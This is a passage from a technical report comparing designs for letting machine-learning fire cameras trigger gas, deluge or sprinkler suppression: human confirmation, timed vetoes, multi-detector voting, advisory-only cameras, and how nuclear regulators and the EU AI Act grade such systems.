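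Road tunnels are a closer match for machine-learning detectors, because operators there already use live video to decide whether an alarm is a real fire before they choose the zone and start the deluge. PIARC's *Road Tunnels Manual* describes deluge as by far the most common type of fixed suppression in tunnels. The National Academies review gives two reasons for keeping the operator involved. Video detection produces nuisance alarms when it is sensitive enough to detect fires quickly, and tunnel fires can change so fast that starting suppression from detectors alone is "not foolproof". The video software in the review looks for changes such as brightness, contrast and motion, so its false alarm record may not apply to neural networks.

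Some tunnel owners add a fallback in case the operator does nothing. South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *TUN-FIRE-DC1 Tunnel Fire Detection and Suppression Systems* (2024) requires the fire control system to start the deluge if nobody acknowledges a heat alarm within a time that the user sets. The department's other time limits, together with the detection times in the National Academies review, give a rough timetable.

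| Step | Stated time |
|---|---|
| Infrared detector with camera responds | within 60 seconds in tests |
| Heat-sensing cable responds | within 90 seconds in tests |
| Heat alarm signal is sent | less than 2 seconds |
| Operator acknowledges the alarm | set by the user |
| Deluge reaches its full rate | within 60 seconds of activation |

With a heat-sensing cable, the fixed steps take up to 152 seconds. If the owner wants full flow four minutes after ignition, the operator has 88 seconds. That target is sensible because, in the Singapore tests, a deluge started at four minutes kept the fire far smaller than one started at eight. The 88 seconds is only an illustration, because the detection times come from different fires, but it shows that there can be time for a human check in a tunnel, provided someone is watching.

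Strictly speaking, the South Australian design gives the operator a veto, since water flows if nobody responds. Acknowledging an alarm takes less thought than judging it, but it stops the automatic release. The specification sets no further deadline for starting the water if the operator then hesitates.

The fallback has to choose the zones without the operator. It opens at least the zone with the alarm and the next one downstream, in case heat has drifted along the tunnel. The water supply has to serve any three zones at once at the full rate. If the fallback opens two zones in the wrong place, the operator can open only one more at that rate until someone closes them. The fallback also depends on the heat-sensing cable. A camera alarm alone does not start the timer, so even in this tunnel the camera has less control over release than the cable.

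### Cameras that look for wildfires

The largest everyday use of human confirmation with machine-learning fire detectors is outdoors. In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* described how a camera in Arizona's Coconino National Forest picked up something that looked like smoke. Human analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forestry agency and its largest electric utility. Firefighters contained the fire before it passed 7 acres (2.8 hectares).

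ALERTCalifornia, a network run along similar lines, has about 1,240 cameras. Its founder, Neal Driscoll, says the human check keeps false positives low and helps to train the software. A meteorologist at the Arizona utility says the cameras give notice an average of about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. The article doesn't report how many alarms the analysts reject or how many of those are real fires, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how accurate it is.

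Forest fire detection is a limited guide to whether a person should confirm an alarm before a suppression system is triggered. A dispatcher can recall a fire engine sent to a dust cloud, losing mostly time and attention, but nobody can recall carbon dioxide released by a false alarm. Confirmation is therefore more valuable indoors than in a forest.

Time pressure can weaken the case for confirmation in a building. With a 45-minute head start on a forest fire, an analyst can spend five minutes checking a doubtful picture and still give firefighters 40 extra minutes. In a warehouse of plastic pallets, five minutes would be longer than the camera's entire head start. Confirmation carries little risk in the forest because the head start is long and a wrong dispatch does little harm, but a building may have neither advantage.

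### Accidents that confirmation would not have prevented

Opponents of confirmation can also cite the accident record. Most of the deaths came from maintenance, faulty panels or people who worked the wrong control, and requiring someone to confirm alarms would have prevented none of those. Ships mostly rely on manual release, yet they account for 24 of the EPA's 62 incidents, a share the agency considers disproportionate. The agency suggests that too few crew members are trained on the system and that some ships have exposed release cables.

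By contrast, most of Germany's many carbon dioxide systems release automatically, even in occupied rooms, but the EPA found only one German accident without a fire. It killed two people at a Dresden art gallery in 1993 and happened because a faulty installation allowed a technician to select the release button. The EPA credits the good record to certified installers, independent approval and yearly inspections. The comparison is incomplete because German records do not separate deaths from the gas during fires from deaths caused by the fire itself. It still suggests that good installation and maintenance save more lives than changing who releases the gas.

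Advocates of confirmation have to concede most of this. The accidents show how much harm a discharge can do, but they are poor evidence of how often a detector would cause one. The estimate of harm also needs adjusting, because in Idaho the gas arrived without warning, whereas a system that responds to a false alarm should sound a warning and wait before releasing gas. That gives people a chance to leave, and probably explains why false alarms killed so few of the people in the EPA's record.

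Cameras may change how often false alarms cause discharges. The EPA's record ends before neural networks were used to detect fire, and the few false-alarm discharges in it came from older detectors, so the low count is no assurance about the new equipment. If an owner connects a camera that gives more false alarms than those detectors, and no one checks its alarms before release, false alarms will cause more discharges. The argument for confirmation therefore rests mainly on the false alarm rate of the particular camera, and only partly on past accidents.

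Some recorded accidents began with a manual control, but they aren't a reason to prefer automatic release. Automatic systems usually have manual release stations too, so removing the automatic link adds no new button that someone could press by mistake. In France in 1986, an operator in a data centre pulled the manual release when he meant to use the switch between automatic and manual operation, and one person died. In a Japanese car park in 1995, a child who was locked in pressed the discharge button, and two people died.

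Confirmation can also be designed to protect against some faults that begin in the panel. A defect like the one in Idaho can release the gas without approval if the person's decision is only a signal to the panel, but the panel cannot release the gas alone if the person must open a separate valve by hand. However, that valve also stays shut in a real fire until somebody reaches it.

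## The case for automatic release with a delay, a second detector or a veto

Supporters of a compromise agree that people can catch false alarms, but they want the system to release the agent if the guard is asleep, away or undecided. Besides a delay, a second detector or a veto, an owner can fit a switch that turns off automatic release while people are in the room. British guidance for gas systems already combines several of these safeguards.

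### A deadline for the person

NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, shows how such a deadline can work, although it applies to the evacuation alarm and not to the release of an agent. Sounders normally have to start within 10 seconds of a detector responding. With the local authority's approval, a building may use a positive alarm sequence instead. Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, describes the steps in the code's 2016 edition:

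1. A detector responds, and a signal appears at the control panel.
2. Someone has to acknowledge the signal within 15 seconds, or the evacuation alarm sounds.
3. After that, trained staff have 180 seconds to find the cause and reset the panel.
4. If they don't reset it in time, or if a second device responds, the evacuation alarm sounds.

An absent guard therefore delays the alarm by 15 seconds, and a guard who acknowledges the signal and then does nothing delays it by at most 195 seconds. The South Australian tunnel specification has no second deadline. In the positive alarm sequence, a mistaken reset can still silence a real alarm, though a fire that keeps burning should set off the detector again.

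The same code permits a presignal system, in which the first alarm goes only to a constantly staffed station, where a person decides whether to sound the general alarm. This is human confirmation applied to evacuation, and the code does not limit how long the person may take. According to Rietz, presignal systems are rare and closely scrutinized because of this delay.

An engineer could borrow the positive alarm sequence for a gas system, but its 195-second delay would let a medium-growth fire grow from 42 kW at the alarm to about 760 kW before the gas flowed. The more useful part to borrow is the rule that the system acts if the person does nothing.

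In the hypothetical example from the start of this report, the detector misses 4 fires in 100, and the guard approves 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones. Suppose the guard is also away from the desk a fifth of the time.

| Design | Discharges per 100 fires | Discharges per 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | 96 | 100 |
| Human confirmation | 73 | 8 |
| Automatic release with a veto | 92 | 28 |

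Compared with having a guard who never leaves, the absences lead to 18 fewer discharges per 100 fires under confirmation and 18 more unneeded discharges per 100 false alarms under a veto. An owner who fears a fire more than an unneeded discharge would choose the veto.

The table assumes that the guard always decides before the countdown ends. If half of the false alarms take longer than the countdown to recognize, the guard stops 36 of them instead of 72, and 64 end in a discharge.

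### Delays and hold buttons in gas systems

Gas systems have a much shorter countdown. FIA's *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from the British fire industry's trade association, describes the usual sequence. One detector starts a first-stage alarm, a second detector starts a second-stage alarm with a different sound, and the system releases the gas after a delay of up to 30 seconds. The delay gives people time to leave, fans time to run down and dampers time to close. The insurer AXA XL considers 20 to 30 seconds adequate for many carbon dioxide systems.

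A fire grows far less during a 30-second delay than during a three-minute check. In 30 seconds, a medium fire would grow from 42 to about 95 kW, and an ultra-fast one from 42 to about 380 kW. After three minutes, they would reach 674 and 7,130 kW. Fires in data halls usually start slowly, so they should grow even less during the delay. FIA points out that international standards now let inert gas systems take 120 seconds to discharge, instead of 60, where they protect against slow fires.

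However, 30 seconds is rarely long enough to investigate on foot, although a guard with a live picture of the room might decide in time. Large data centres have biometric locks and double-door "man-traps" that can delay a responder by more than 30 seconds. Sending people towards a possible fire is also dangerous, and the FIA considers it generally safer for them to leave at the first alarm.

One solution is to put the extra time earlier in the sequence. FIA suggests a timer that enforces a gap between the first and second stages, followed by the shortest practical countdown. Staff can then investigate while only one detector has responded and the countdown has not started. If they find a real fire, they can press a yellow manual release point to release the gas at once. FIA recommends rapid release for flammable liquids, where a fire grows quickly.

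During the countdown, people can delay the gas release by holding down a button. US standards call it an abort switch, which is misleading because it doesn't normally cancel the release. According to EFCOG's *NFPA 2001, "Standard on Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems, 2018" Review Summary*, the standard defines the switch as a control that extends the countdown. In the British version, pressing the button stops the countdown and letting go restarts it from the beginning. In another common version, the countdown resumes where it stopped, so a person who lets go with five seconds left has five seconds to get out.

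This kind of button works well when nobody is there, because the gas is released on schedule unless someone holds the button down. It also works when someone presses it, finds a serious fire and runs. In ORR Protection's *Accidental System Discharge Training and Malfunctions*, a trainer from a fire protection company tells staff to let go, leave and allow the system to discharge if the fire is too much for a hand extinguisher. The button works less well when someone freezes while holding it, because the gas stays in the cylinders until they let go.

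A control that keeps blocking the release after the person lets go is riskier. It is worse than human confirmation, because the system can't release until someone comes back and undoes an earlier decision. Advanced's *Consultant Specification for ExGo*, written for a release panel, lists an emergency hold device and an emergency abort device as separate options under the European panel standard, EN 12094-1, so a buyer has to find out what each device does after someone lets go.

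The delay can also fail. In the Idaho accident, an electrical panel released carbon dioxide with no warning. According to AXA XL, the US carbon dioxide standard, NFPA 12, has required pneumatic delays and pneumatic alarms since its 2005 edition on systems that could endanger life. These devices run on gas pressure, so they do not need a working panel. They would probably have given the Idaho workers some seconds to get out.

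### Two detectors that must agree

Coincidence detection uses a second detector, rather than a person, to check the first. Let *p* be the chance that a harmless event, such as a burst of steam, sets off one detector, and let *m* be the chance that one detector misses a real fire. Suppose for now that the detectors err independently.

If both of two detectors must respond, a false release requires both to be wrong, which has probability *p*². The system misses a fire if either detector misses it, which has probability 1 − (1 − *m*)². If two of three must respond, a false release happens when exactly two or all three are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The same formula with *m* in place of *p* gives the probability of a missed fire, because the system misses a fire only if at least two detectors miss it.

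With *p* at 10% and *m* at 4%, the results are as follows.

| Rule for release | False releases per 100 harmless events | Fires missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10 | 4 |
| Either of two | 19 | 0.2 |
| Both of two | 1 | 7.8 |
| Two of three | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Requiring two detectors to alarm before release prevents nine in ten false releases but nearly doubles the number of missed fires. Two-out-of-three voting produces fewer false releases and fewer missed fires than a single detector, but it requires two more detectors.

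The vote also tolerates a broken detector better. If one of a pair goes dead, the "both of two" system can never release automatically. If one of three goes dead, the other two can still trigger a release together, although the system misses 7.8 fires in 100 until someone repairs the dead detector. If a detector is instead stuck in alarm, the pair releases whenever the other one responds, and the trio releases whenever either of the other two does.

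#### When one cause fools both

Most of the benefit of a second detector depends on its false alarms being independent of the first's, which is a generous assumption. Let *r* be the chance that the second detector gives a false alarm when the first has. The chance that both do is then *p* × *r*. If the detectors are independent, *r* equals *p*, and the chance is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the second gives a false alarm half the times that the first does, the chance is 10% × 50%, or 5%. If the same causes always trigger false alarms in both, the chance is 10%, the same as with one detector.

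In data halls, a single event often triggers several detectors. FIA describes an electrical arc in a failing power distribution unit, which goes out by itself but leaves a cloud large enough to trigger several smoke detectors. A broken air-conditioning pipe can release refrigerant that reaches many detectors in quick succession. Even a small component that burns out can trigger several detectors, because the cooling air carries the fumes round the room. In all these cases the second-stage alarm comes almost immediately, so staff lose the time they were meant to have to investigate.

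Two cameras with the same neural network would probably share even more errors. If one classifies the wall lamp in the data hall as fire, the other probably will too, unless a rack blocks its view of the lamp. Pairing the camera with a smoke detector is more promising, since the lamp produces no smoke. But welding produces bright light and smoke, so it could still set off both.

Under the "both of two" rule, combining different sensors increases the number of missed fires because the sensors tend to miss different ones. A smouldering power supply might set off the smoke detector long before the camera registers anything, and the gas would not be released until the camera detected the fire too. If two identical detectors missed the same fires, the pair would miss only 4 in 100 instead of 7.8. An owner who wants sensors different enough to reject false alarms therefore has a good reason to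 install three and release the gas when any two detect a fire.

Requiring two detectors to agree also delays the response, because the panel has to wait for the slower one. NFPA 72 compensates by requiring closer spacing when an evacuation alarm depends on two detectors, at most 0.7 times the normal distance according to Rietz. Each detector then covers about half the usual area (0.7² is 0.49), so the room needs roughly twice as many. Rietz says this usually makes the arrangement too expensive for ordinary alarm systems, which rarely use it. In a gas system, the cost of an unneeded discharge makes the extra detectors easier to justify.

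### Automatic when empty, manual when occupied

The best reason to delay a gas discharge is the danger to people, which disappears when the room is empty. Many gas systems can therefore be switched between an automatic mode, in which the detectors can start a discharge, and a manual mode, in which they only raise the alarm and a person has to release the gas. The data hall's system could run in automatic mode at night and be switched to manual when a technician comes in.

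The British code of practice for these systems is BS 7273-1, *Code of practice for the operation of fire protection measures* (BSI, 2008), which is still current. According to IFSEC Global, British guidance allows the system in an occupied room to stay in automatic mode if the room has hold buttons. FIA objects to using manual mode just to avoid false discharges, because staff may leave the system in manual when they go home, and then no one is there to release the gas.

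US rules are stricter where the gas is more dangerous or is released without a delay. The military construction guide on the WBDG website tells designers not to use total flooding with carbon dioxide in normally occupied spaces. Elsewhere it calls for keyed inhibit switches, lockout valves and a delay long enough for people to get out under the worst conditions.

A lockout valve physically closes the pipe, so it still works if the panel malfunctions. NFPA (2024) also uses lockout valves in a revision of NFPA 2001, the standard for clean-agent gases. The revision allows a system to have no delay where waiting would do too much harm, for example in aerosol filling rooms and automated paint spray booths, but only if a supervised valve locks the system out whenever people are in the space. The panel monitors a supervised valve's position and reports if it is wrong.

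Japan adopted a similar combination after three accidents with carbon dioxide systems. The City of Yokohama lists them as Nagoya in December 2020, Tokyo's Minato ward in January 2021, and a mechanical car park under an apartment building in Tokyo's Shinjuku ward in April 2021. The three accidents killed 7 people and injured 13, according to *既存の二酸化炭素消火設備に関する遡及内容について*, a City of Kyoto notice to building owners.

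The new rules took effect on 1 April 2023. Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *消防法施行令の一部を改正する政令等について* (2022), the national government's summary of the changes, includes these requirements for total flooding systems with carbon dioxide:

- An automatic system starts only after two or more fire signals.
- The release controls include an emergency stop that signals the panel to halt the discharge.
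- When people enter the protected space for construction, maintenance or inspection, the shut-off valve stays closed and the mode switch stays in manual.
- After a discharge, nobody enters until the gas has been cleared.

Owners of existing systems had until 31 March 2024 to fit the valve. They did not have to add the emergency stop, which is compulsory only in new systems, according to the City of Kyoto notice. That order of priority seems reasonable, because the two-signal rule guards against a false alarm, but a closed valve also protects workers from a wrong button or a faulty panel. Lim, in *Seoul City Warns of Carbon Dioxide Fire Extinguishing System Gas Leak Accidents*, reports six releases in Seoul from 2018 to March 2022, which killed four people and injured 25. Careless operation during inspections caused four of the six.

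A machine could set the mode so that staff don't have to remember to do it. In 2022, South Korea's National Fire Agency said it would consider, as a long-term plan, heat or motion detectors that stop a discharge when they detect someone in the room, according to Asia Economy's *Preventing 'Carbon Dioxide Suffocation'... Expanding Fire Extinguishing Agents That Put Out Fires*. A camera that already detects fire could plausibly detect people too. But errors in either direction would be serious. A motion detector may miss someone who has collapsed, and a heat detector that mistakes a small fire for a person would block the gas when it is needed.

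### Discharging in stages

A system can also respond in steps, starting with the least disruptive action and discharging the gas last. In the data hall, the camera's first alarm might only sound a warning and call the guard. If a smoke detector then responded, the system could stop the ventilation and cut power to the affected rack. It would close the dampers, run the countdown and release the gas only after that.

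Cutting the power could make releasing the gas unnecessary. A power supply that overheats because current is flowing through it may stop smoking once the current stops, and the guard can hold back the gas while checking. But cutting the power also shuts down the servers on that rack. Each stage needs enough evidence to justify the disruption it causes, so an owner might let a camera alarm alone trigger the sounder, but not the power cut and certainly not the gas.

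People in the building need to know which stage the system has reached. IFSEC Global describes one tone for a single detector, another for two, and a third while somebody is pressing a hold button. From the third tone, a colleague outside the room can tell that the gas release now depends on the person at the button rather than the countdown.

Double-interlock pre-action sprinklers apply the same principle to water, since the pipes stay dry until both a detector has responded and a head has opened. A double interlock would probably have prevented the water damage at Moss Landing in 2021, where smoke alone caused the pipes to fill and there was no fire to open a head.

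The second condition in a double interlock delays the water in a real fire, because the pipes start to fill only when a sprinkler head opens. The fire keeps growing while water replaces the air in the pipes. With a single interlock, the pipes can fill while the fire is still too small to open a head, so water is ready when one opens. A double interlock makes most sense where water in the pipes is itself a hazard, as in a deep-freeze store.

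### A second machine as the checker

Another machine can also check a doubtful alarm. In October 2026, The National reported on a trial of a system called Aman in Sharjah, United Arab Emirates. When a building's fire alarm goes off, thermal cameras scan for flames, smoke and unusual heat. Where there is no camera, a drone can fly to the site and send pictures to the command centre. At a demonstration in an industrial area, the organizers set fire to a container and a damaged car, and a drone flew over to verify the fire.

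The trial involves dispatching fire crews, not discharging a suppression agent, so wrongly rejecting an alarm delays the fire engines but does not disable any sprinklers. It's also unclear how much the machine decides. The director of Saned, which developed Aman, says artificial intelligence verifies the fire, while a civil defence officer says officials use the drone's pictures to verify reports, which is closer to human confirmation.

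Saned's presentation cited about 13,700 connected buildings and 500 verified fires reported to the authority. Those figures show that the system operates on a large scale, but judging its accuracy would also require knowing how many alarms the cameras and drones rejected and how many of those were real.

A machine verifier in a release circuit would affect errors in the same way as any second detector. If it had to approve every discharge, it would reduce false releases but add its own missed fires. If it could only stop a discharge, it would work like a guard with a veto who is always on duty. The difference matters most when the verifier has no usable picture, perhaps because smoke has covered the lens. The gas would then stay in the cylinders if approval were required, but would be released if the verifier had only a veto. Since a real fire is likely to produce thick smoke, the veto is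 safer for the building, provided that the room is empty.

The need for speed also limits which verifiers would be suitable. A fixed camera could return a picture within the 30-second countdown. A drone that has to take off and cross an industrial estate probably couldn't, and fire would spread too quickly through a warehouse of plastic pallets to delay release until it arrived.

### Added parts, lost time and forgotten switches

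Critics of the compromise argue that each safeguard can prevent a discharge that the building needs. Suppose that release depends on four added items, such as a second detector, a timer, a mode switch and a lockout valve, and that each is working and correctly set 99% of the time. All four would be ready at once only about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). The safeguards would then block a needed discharge about as often as the hypothetical detector misses a fire. Redundant parts, as in two-out-of-three voting, can reduce this risk, but they add cost and testing.

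Small delays also add up. An owner might set the system to wait in turn for several camera frames, a second detector, an investigation timer and a countdown, and also add a hold button. NFPA 72 generally does not allow a presignal system to have the other permitted delays as well, because the alarm could then come far too late. A gas system needs a similar limit on its total delay, based on the fire. If the agent has to flow within 60 seconds of the first alarm and the countdown takes 30, all the other delays have to fit into the remaining 30.

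Rietz's more basic objection is that the permitted delays are meant for buildings with a particular response plan and are not a remedy for a system that often gives false alarms. An owner with such a system should find and fix the cause. This objection applies with some force to machine-learning cameras. A veto might make a poor camera look acceptable for a while, but somebody would still have to stop every false alarm before it triggered a release.

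Perhaps the most practical worry is that staff will leave a switch in the wrong position. If they forget to return the data hall to automatic mode on one night in twenty, the empty room has no automatic protection on those nights, however good the detectors are. According to EFCOG, the 2018 edition of NFPA 2001 requires a lock or key on the switch that disconnects the release circuit, and at least a monthly check that the panel has power and shows no fault. A wrong setting found only at a monthly check will have lasted about two weeks on average. A switch or valve that signals its position to a staffed desk can cut that to minutes.

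Some actions leave the system disabled even after people release the buttons. In ORR Protection's training session, an employee described pressing the abort switch and then removing the control head from the cylinder. Until someone refits the head, a later fire can trigger every detector, meet the voting requirement and outlast the timer without releasing any gas.

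## The case for keeping machine learning out of the release circuit

The most cautious position is that a machine-learning detector should have no control over the suppression system. In this advisory-only design, the detector analyzes camera images of a data hall and alerts a guard when one looks like fire, while conventional smoke or heat detectors on separate wiring trigger the gas release. Supporters want the early warning, but they do not want a discharge to depend on a decision rule that nobody can fully inspect.

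### What an advisory camera can do

The matrix that defines what each input can trigger does not link an advisory camera to the gas release. The camera's alarm sends a picture to the guard, who can switch off the power supply, use an extinguisher on the rack or press the manual release. If nobody responds, the conventional detectors still release the gas once enough smoke or heat reaches them.

Human confirmation lacks that fallback, so if the camera misses a fire, the system releases no gas unless somebody notices the fire.

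Suppose that the conventional detectors and the camera each miss 4 fires in 100, independently of each other. As in the earlier invented example, the guard, when present, releases the gas after 95% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, but is away a fifth of the time. The camera and guard then catch about 3 of the 4 fires that the conventional detectors miss (4 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.8), so about 99 fires in 100 get the gas. The guard also releases it after about 8 of every 100 false camera alarms.

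Adding the camera should therefore never reduce the number of fires that get the gas, unless a guard trusts a camera image showing no fire over a smoke detector and holds the abort button during a real fire.

### Why a trained model is hard to approve

The most detailed technical case for caution comes from Idaho National Laboratory. In *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) compared camera-based machine learning with the requirements for digital safety equipment in US nuclear plants. They assumed the worst case, in which the camera replaces equipment that matters to the plant's safety, and offered the work as research, not as licensing guidance.

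One of the researchers' two examples was the fire watch, for which the laboratory had tested detection software in 2019. When a fire protection system is out of service or hazardous work is under way, a plant sends someone to inspect the area, anywhere from every 15 minutes to once per 12-hour shift. A camera in a suitcase or on a cart could replace that person. It would alert people but take no direct protective action, so the researchers did not assess a camera that opens a valve. Their concerns are more serious for such a camera, because its errors would directly affect the plant.

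#### Shared training data

Two cameras can make the same errors even if they come from different manufacturers. Developers often train on the same public image collections and build on the same public models. Al Rashdan and colleagues warn that it is not always possible to find out how much the collections overlap. This can lead to a common cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent devices fail.

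One example is a model that starts to flag firefighters as fire because many of the fire pictures it was trained on include a firefighter. If two manufacturers trained their models on those pictures, their cameras could make the same mistake at the same moment, which would defeat coincidence detection.

Overlap also distorts testing, because a model will score better in the test than it will in the building if some of the test pictures were in its training set. The researchers suggest assembling a separate test collection by hand, or comparing models that have different structures and different training data. They also suggest pairing the camera with a completely different system, such as a thermal camera. Pairing it with conventional smoke detectors would take that idea further, since they don't use training pictures.

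#### Behaviour that is hard to predict or test

Under US nuclear rules, a safety system should give the same output for the same input, within a known time. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe neural networks as inherently non-deterministic. Training the same model twice on the same machine gives different results, and a small change in the input image can change the output.

This objection is partly overstated. Once the developer freezes the model, identical pixels should normally produce the same score. But a camera rarely records identical pixels twice, and nobody can list in advance every change of light or angle that would raise a score from 0.48 to above a threshold of 0.5.

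Camera-based machine-learning detectors are also harder to test routinely. A technician can check a smoke detector with test smoke, but cannot light a fire in a data hall every few months to check a camera system. Playing a video of a fire in front of the camera degrades the picture, while feeding the video straight into the software leaves the lens and sensor untested. The developer would have to show that testing the parts separately is an adequate substitute for testing the whole system.

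#### No agreed measure of software reliability

Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of similar relays. But software faults are design errors, present from the start, that cause a failure only when a particular input arrives. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, there is no accepted method for quantifying software reliability. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept a reliability figure alone, so a developer must also show a sound design and a disciplined development process.

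The same problem affects the software in an ordinary release panel, but an engineer can read and check a rule such as "if two detectors are in alarm, start the timer". The researchers call the mathematics inside a large neural network "incomprehensible" to reviewers, so reviewers have to rely more on testing.

The researchers cite a minimum reliability of 99% for reactor protection systems. To show with 95% confidence that a camera misses no more than 1 fire in 100, a tester would need about 300 representative fires in a row without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Dumitru and Spînu's trial included only 24 fire clips.

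#### Retraining and configuration control

If the model keeps mistaking a wall lamp for fire, engineers can add pictures of the lamp to the training data and retrain it, but retraining can also change how the model responds to every other picture. In a nuclear safety system, retraining therefore counts as a design change, which people who did not do the work have to verify. The plant also cannot control changes to public datasets and models.

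Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend keeping a controlled local copy of the data and model, and turning off learning while the system is in service if bad data could corrupt the model. They also warn that a connection to an outside image database could let an attacker train the system to make mistakes.

A frozen model can make more errors when the scene changes. During a maintenance outage, a plant fills with scaffolding, temporary equipment and workers that may not appear in the training pictures. If the camera triggers the release system, the owner must either accept more errors or retrain the model and get it approved again. The owner of an advisory camera can retrain it after a run of false alarms without touching the approved release system, which may be the advisory design's greatest practical advantage.

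#### What happens when the camera fails

Safety equipment should fail into a safe state, but a gas release circuit may not have one. The room is unprotected if the system withholds the gas when the camera picture freezes, but the gas may kill someone if a fault triggers a discharge. An advisory camera avoids this choice, because a fault can trigger an alert to the guard while the conventional detectors keep working.

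A machine-learning camera is purely advisory only if it cannot interfere with the release panel. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe physical, electrical and communications independence. Here, that would mean that damage to the camera, a short circuit in its power supply or corrupt data on its network could not affect the panel. A camera that sends its warnings through the panel's software could still disable the release, even if it was meant only to advise.

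### Missed fires and the choice of threshold

One judgement in the Idaho study seems to favour automatic release. Al Rashdan and colleagues consider a missed fire a greater risk to a nuclear plant than a false alarm, and suggest measuring a detector mainly by how many fires it misses. An advocate of automatic release could argue that leaving the camera out of the circuit reverses that priority, because it accepts late releases to avoid unneeded ones.

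In a fire watch, a false alarm mostly means that somebody has to walk over and check, but a false alarm that floods an occupied room with carbon dioxide could be fatal. The comparison with a fire watch therefore supports using a sensitive camera more clearly than it supports letting that camera open the valve.

A camera that only alerts a guard can use a lower alarm threshold than one that triggers suppression, because its false alarms do less harm. But in Sandireddy's worst result, a 1% miss rate came with false alarms on more than a fifth of the harmless pictures. A guard who received alarms at close to that rate would soon stop looking at them.

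### How rules grade the machine's share of the decision

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 sorts uses of artificial intelligence into five levels by how much decision-making they leave to the machine, and higher levels may need closer scrutiny. The plan does not apply these levels to fire cameras, so the last column of the table below is an interpretation.

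| Level | Who decides | Closest fire protection design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No artificial intelligence | Heat detector with a fixed set point |
| 1, insight | A person, with machine help that does not affect plant safety | Software that studies past alarms to plan maintenance |
| 2, collaboration | A person checks and carries out the machine's recommendation | Advisory camera, or human confirmation |
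| 3, operation | The machine decides and acts under human oversight | Automatic release with a veto |
| 4, fully autonomous | The machine, with no human intervention | Automatic release without a veto |

A heat detector that opens a valve is at level 0 even though no person takes part. The NRC calls this automation because the system follows a rule somebody wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training determines both when the system acts and what it does. A machine-learning camera that triggers suppression fits neither description neatly, because training shapes when it acts but an engineer decides in advance what it does.

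The levels also don't distinguish an advisory camera from human confirmation, although a missed fire is much less serious with an advisory camera because other detectors can still release the gas. A joint paper by the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators comes closer to making this distinction. According to an NRC summary, it considers how serious an AI failure would be as well as how autonomous the system is.

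ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 international technical report on artificial intelligence and functional safety, makes a similar distinction with its usage levels. Level A covers AI used inside a safety system, with A1 for AI that can make the system's decision automatically and A2 for AI that cannot. Level B covers AI used only to develop the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D it is separate enough to have no effect. A camera that releases the gas automatically would be at level A1. A camera that only advises a guard would probably be at level C, because it influences the guard's decision to release the gas or hold it back.

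#### From levels to approval

The NRC's levels are not yet a licensing rule. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* calls them a "notional framework" and a starting point for discussion. In October 2024, the NRC issued an assessment of where its rules might not fit artificial intelligence. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the contractor, Southwest Research Institute, found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides.

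Some of those guides assume that an operator will take an action that a machine could now take. But most of the underlying regulations require only that the action happens, without specifying a role for humans. The main obstacle to letting a camera trigger fire suppression in a US nuclear plant may therefore be the lack of an agreed way to prove it safe, more than any general rule that a person must decide.

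The institute also called for systems that detect when an input is very different from the training data. If a plastic sheet covered the lens in the data hall, a camera with this ability would report that it could not classify the scene, whereas a simpler camera would report no fire.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been slow to issue guidance on AI. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the agency was considering a single central guide. By September, an NRC working group preferred to let each subject area choose its own form of guidance, and new rulemaking was among its least preferred options (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it difficult to tell whether an application is complete. The agency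 held another workshop on these questions in September 2026 (NRC, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It gives a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre as one example. The servers would run without the alarm, but a fault in it could endanger the building and the people inside.

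Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The European Commission considers none of these exceptions applicable to an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because the system helps prevent damage to the centre and harm to people. The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use for critical infrastructure generally, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, its analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines.

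Making the camera advisory may not take it out of the high-risk category. A camera that only calls a guard does less than the control system in the Commission's example. But Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk*, advice from another law firm, applies the category to tools that monitor fire alarms as well as tools that control them. A data centre owner should probably plan for the high-risk duties with either design. An ordinary pallet warehouse is not listed as critical infrastructure, so its camera would not be high-risk on this ground, even if it released water by itself.

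The EU AI Act does not forbid automatic release. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article normally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for fire alarms.

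Automatic release with a hold button and a mode switch could therefore probably comply, provided staff understood the camera's weaknesses and had a realistic chance to intervene, but a system that nobody could stop would be much harder to defend.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

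### When the conventional detector is too late

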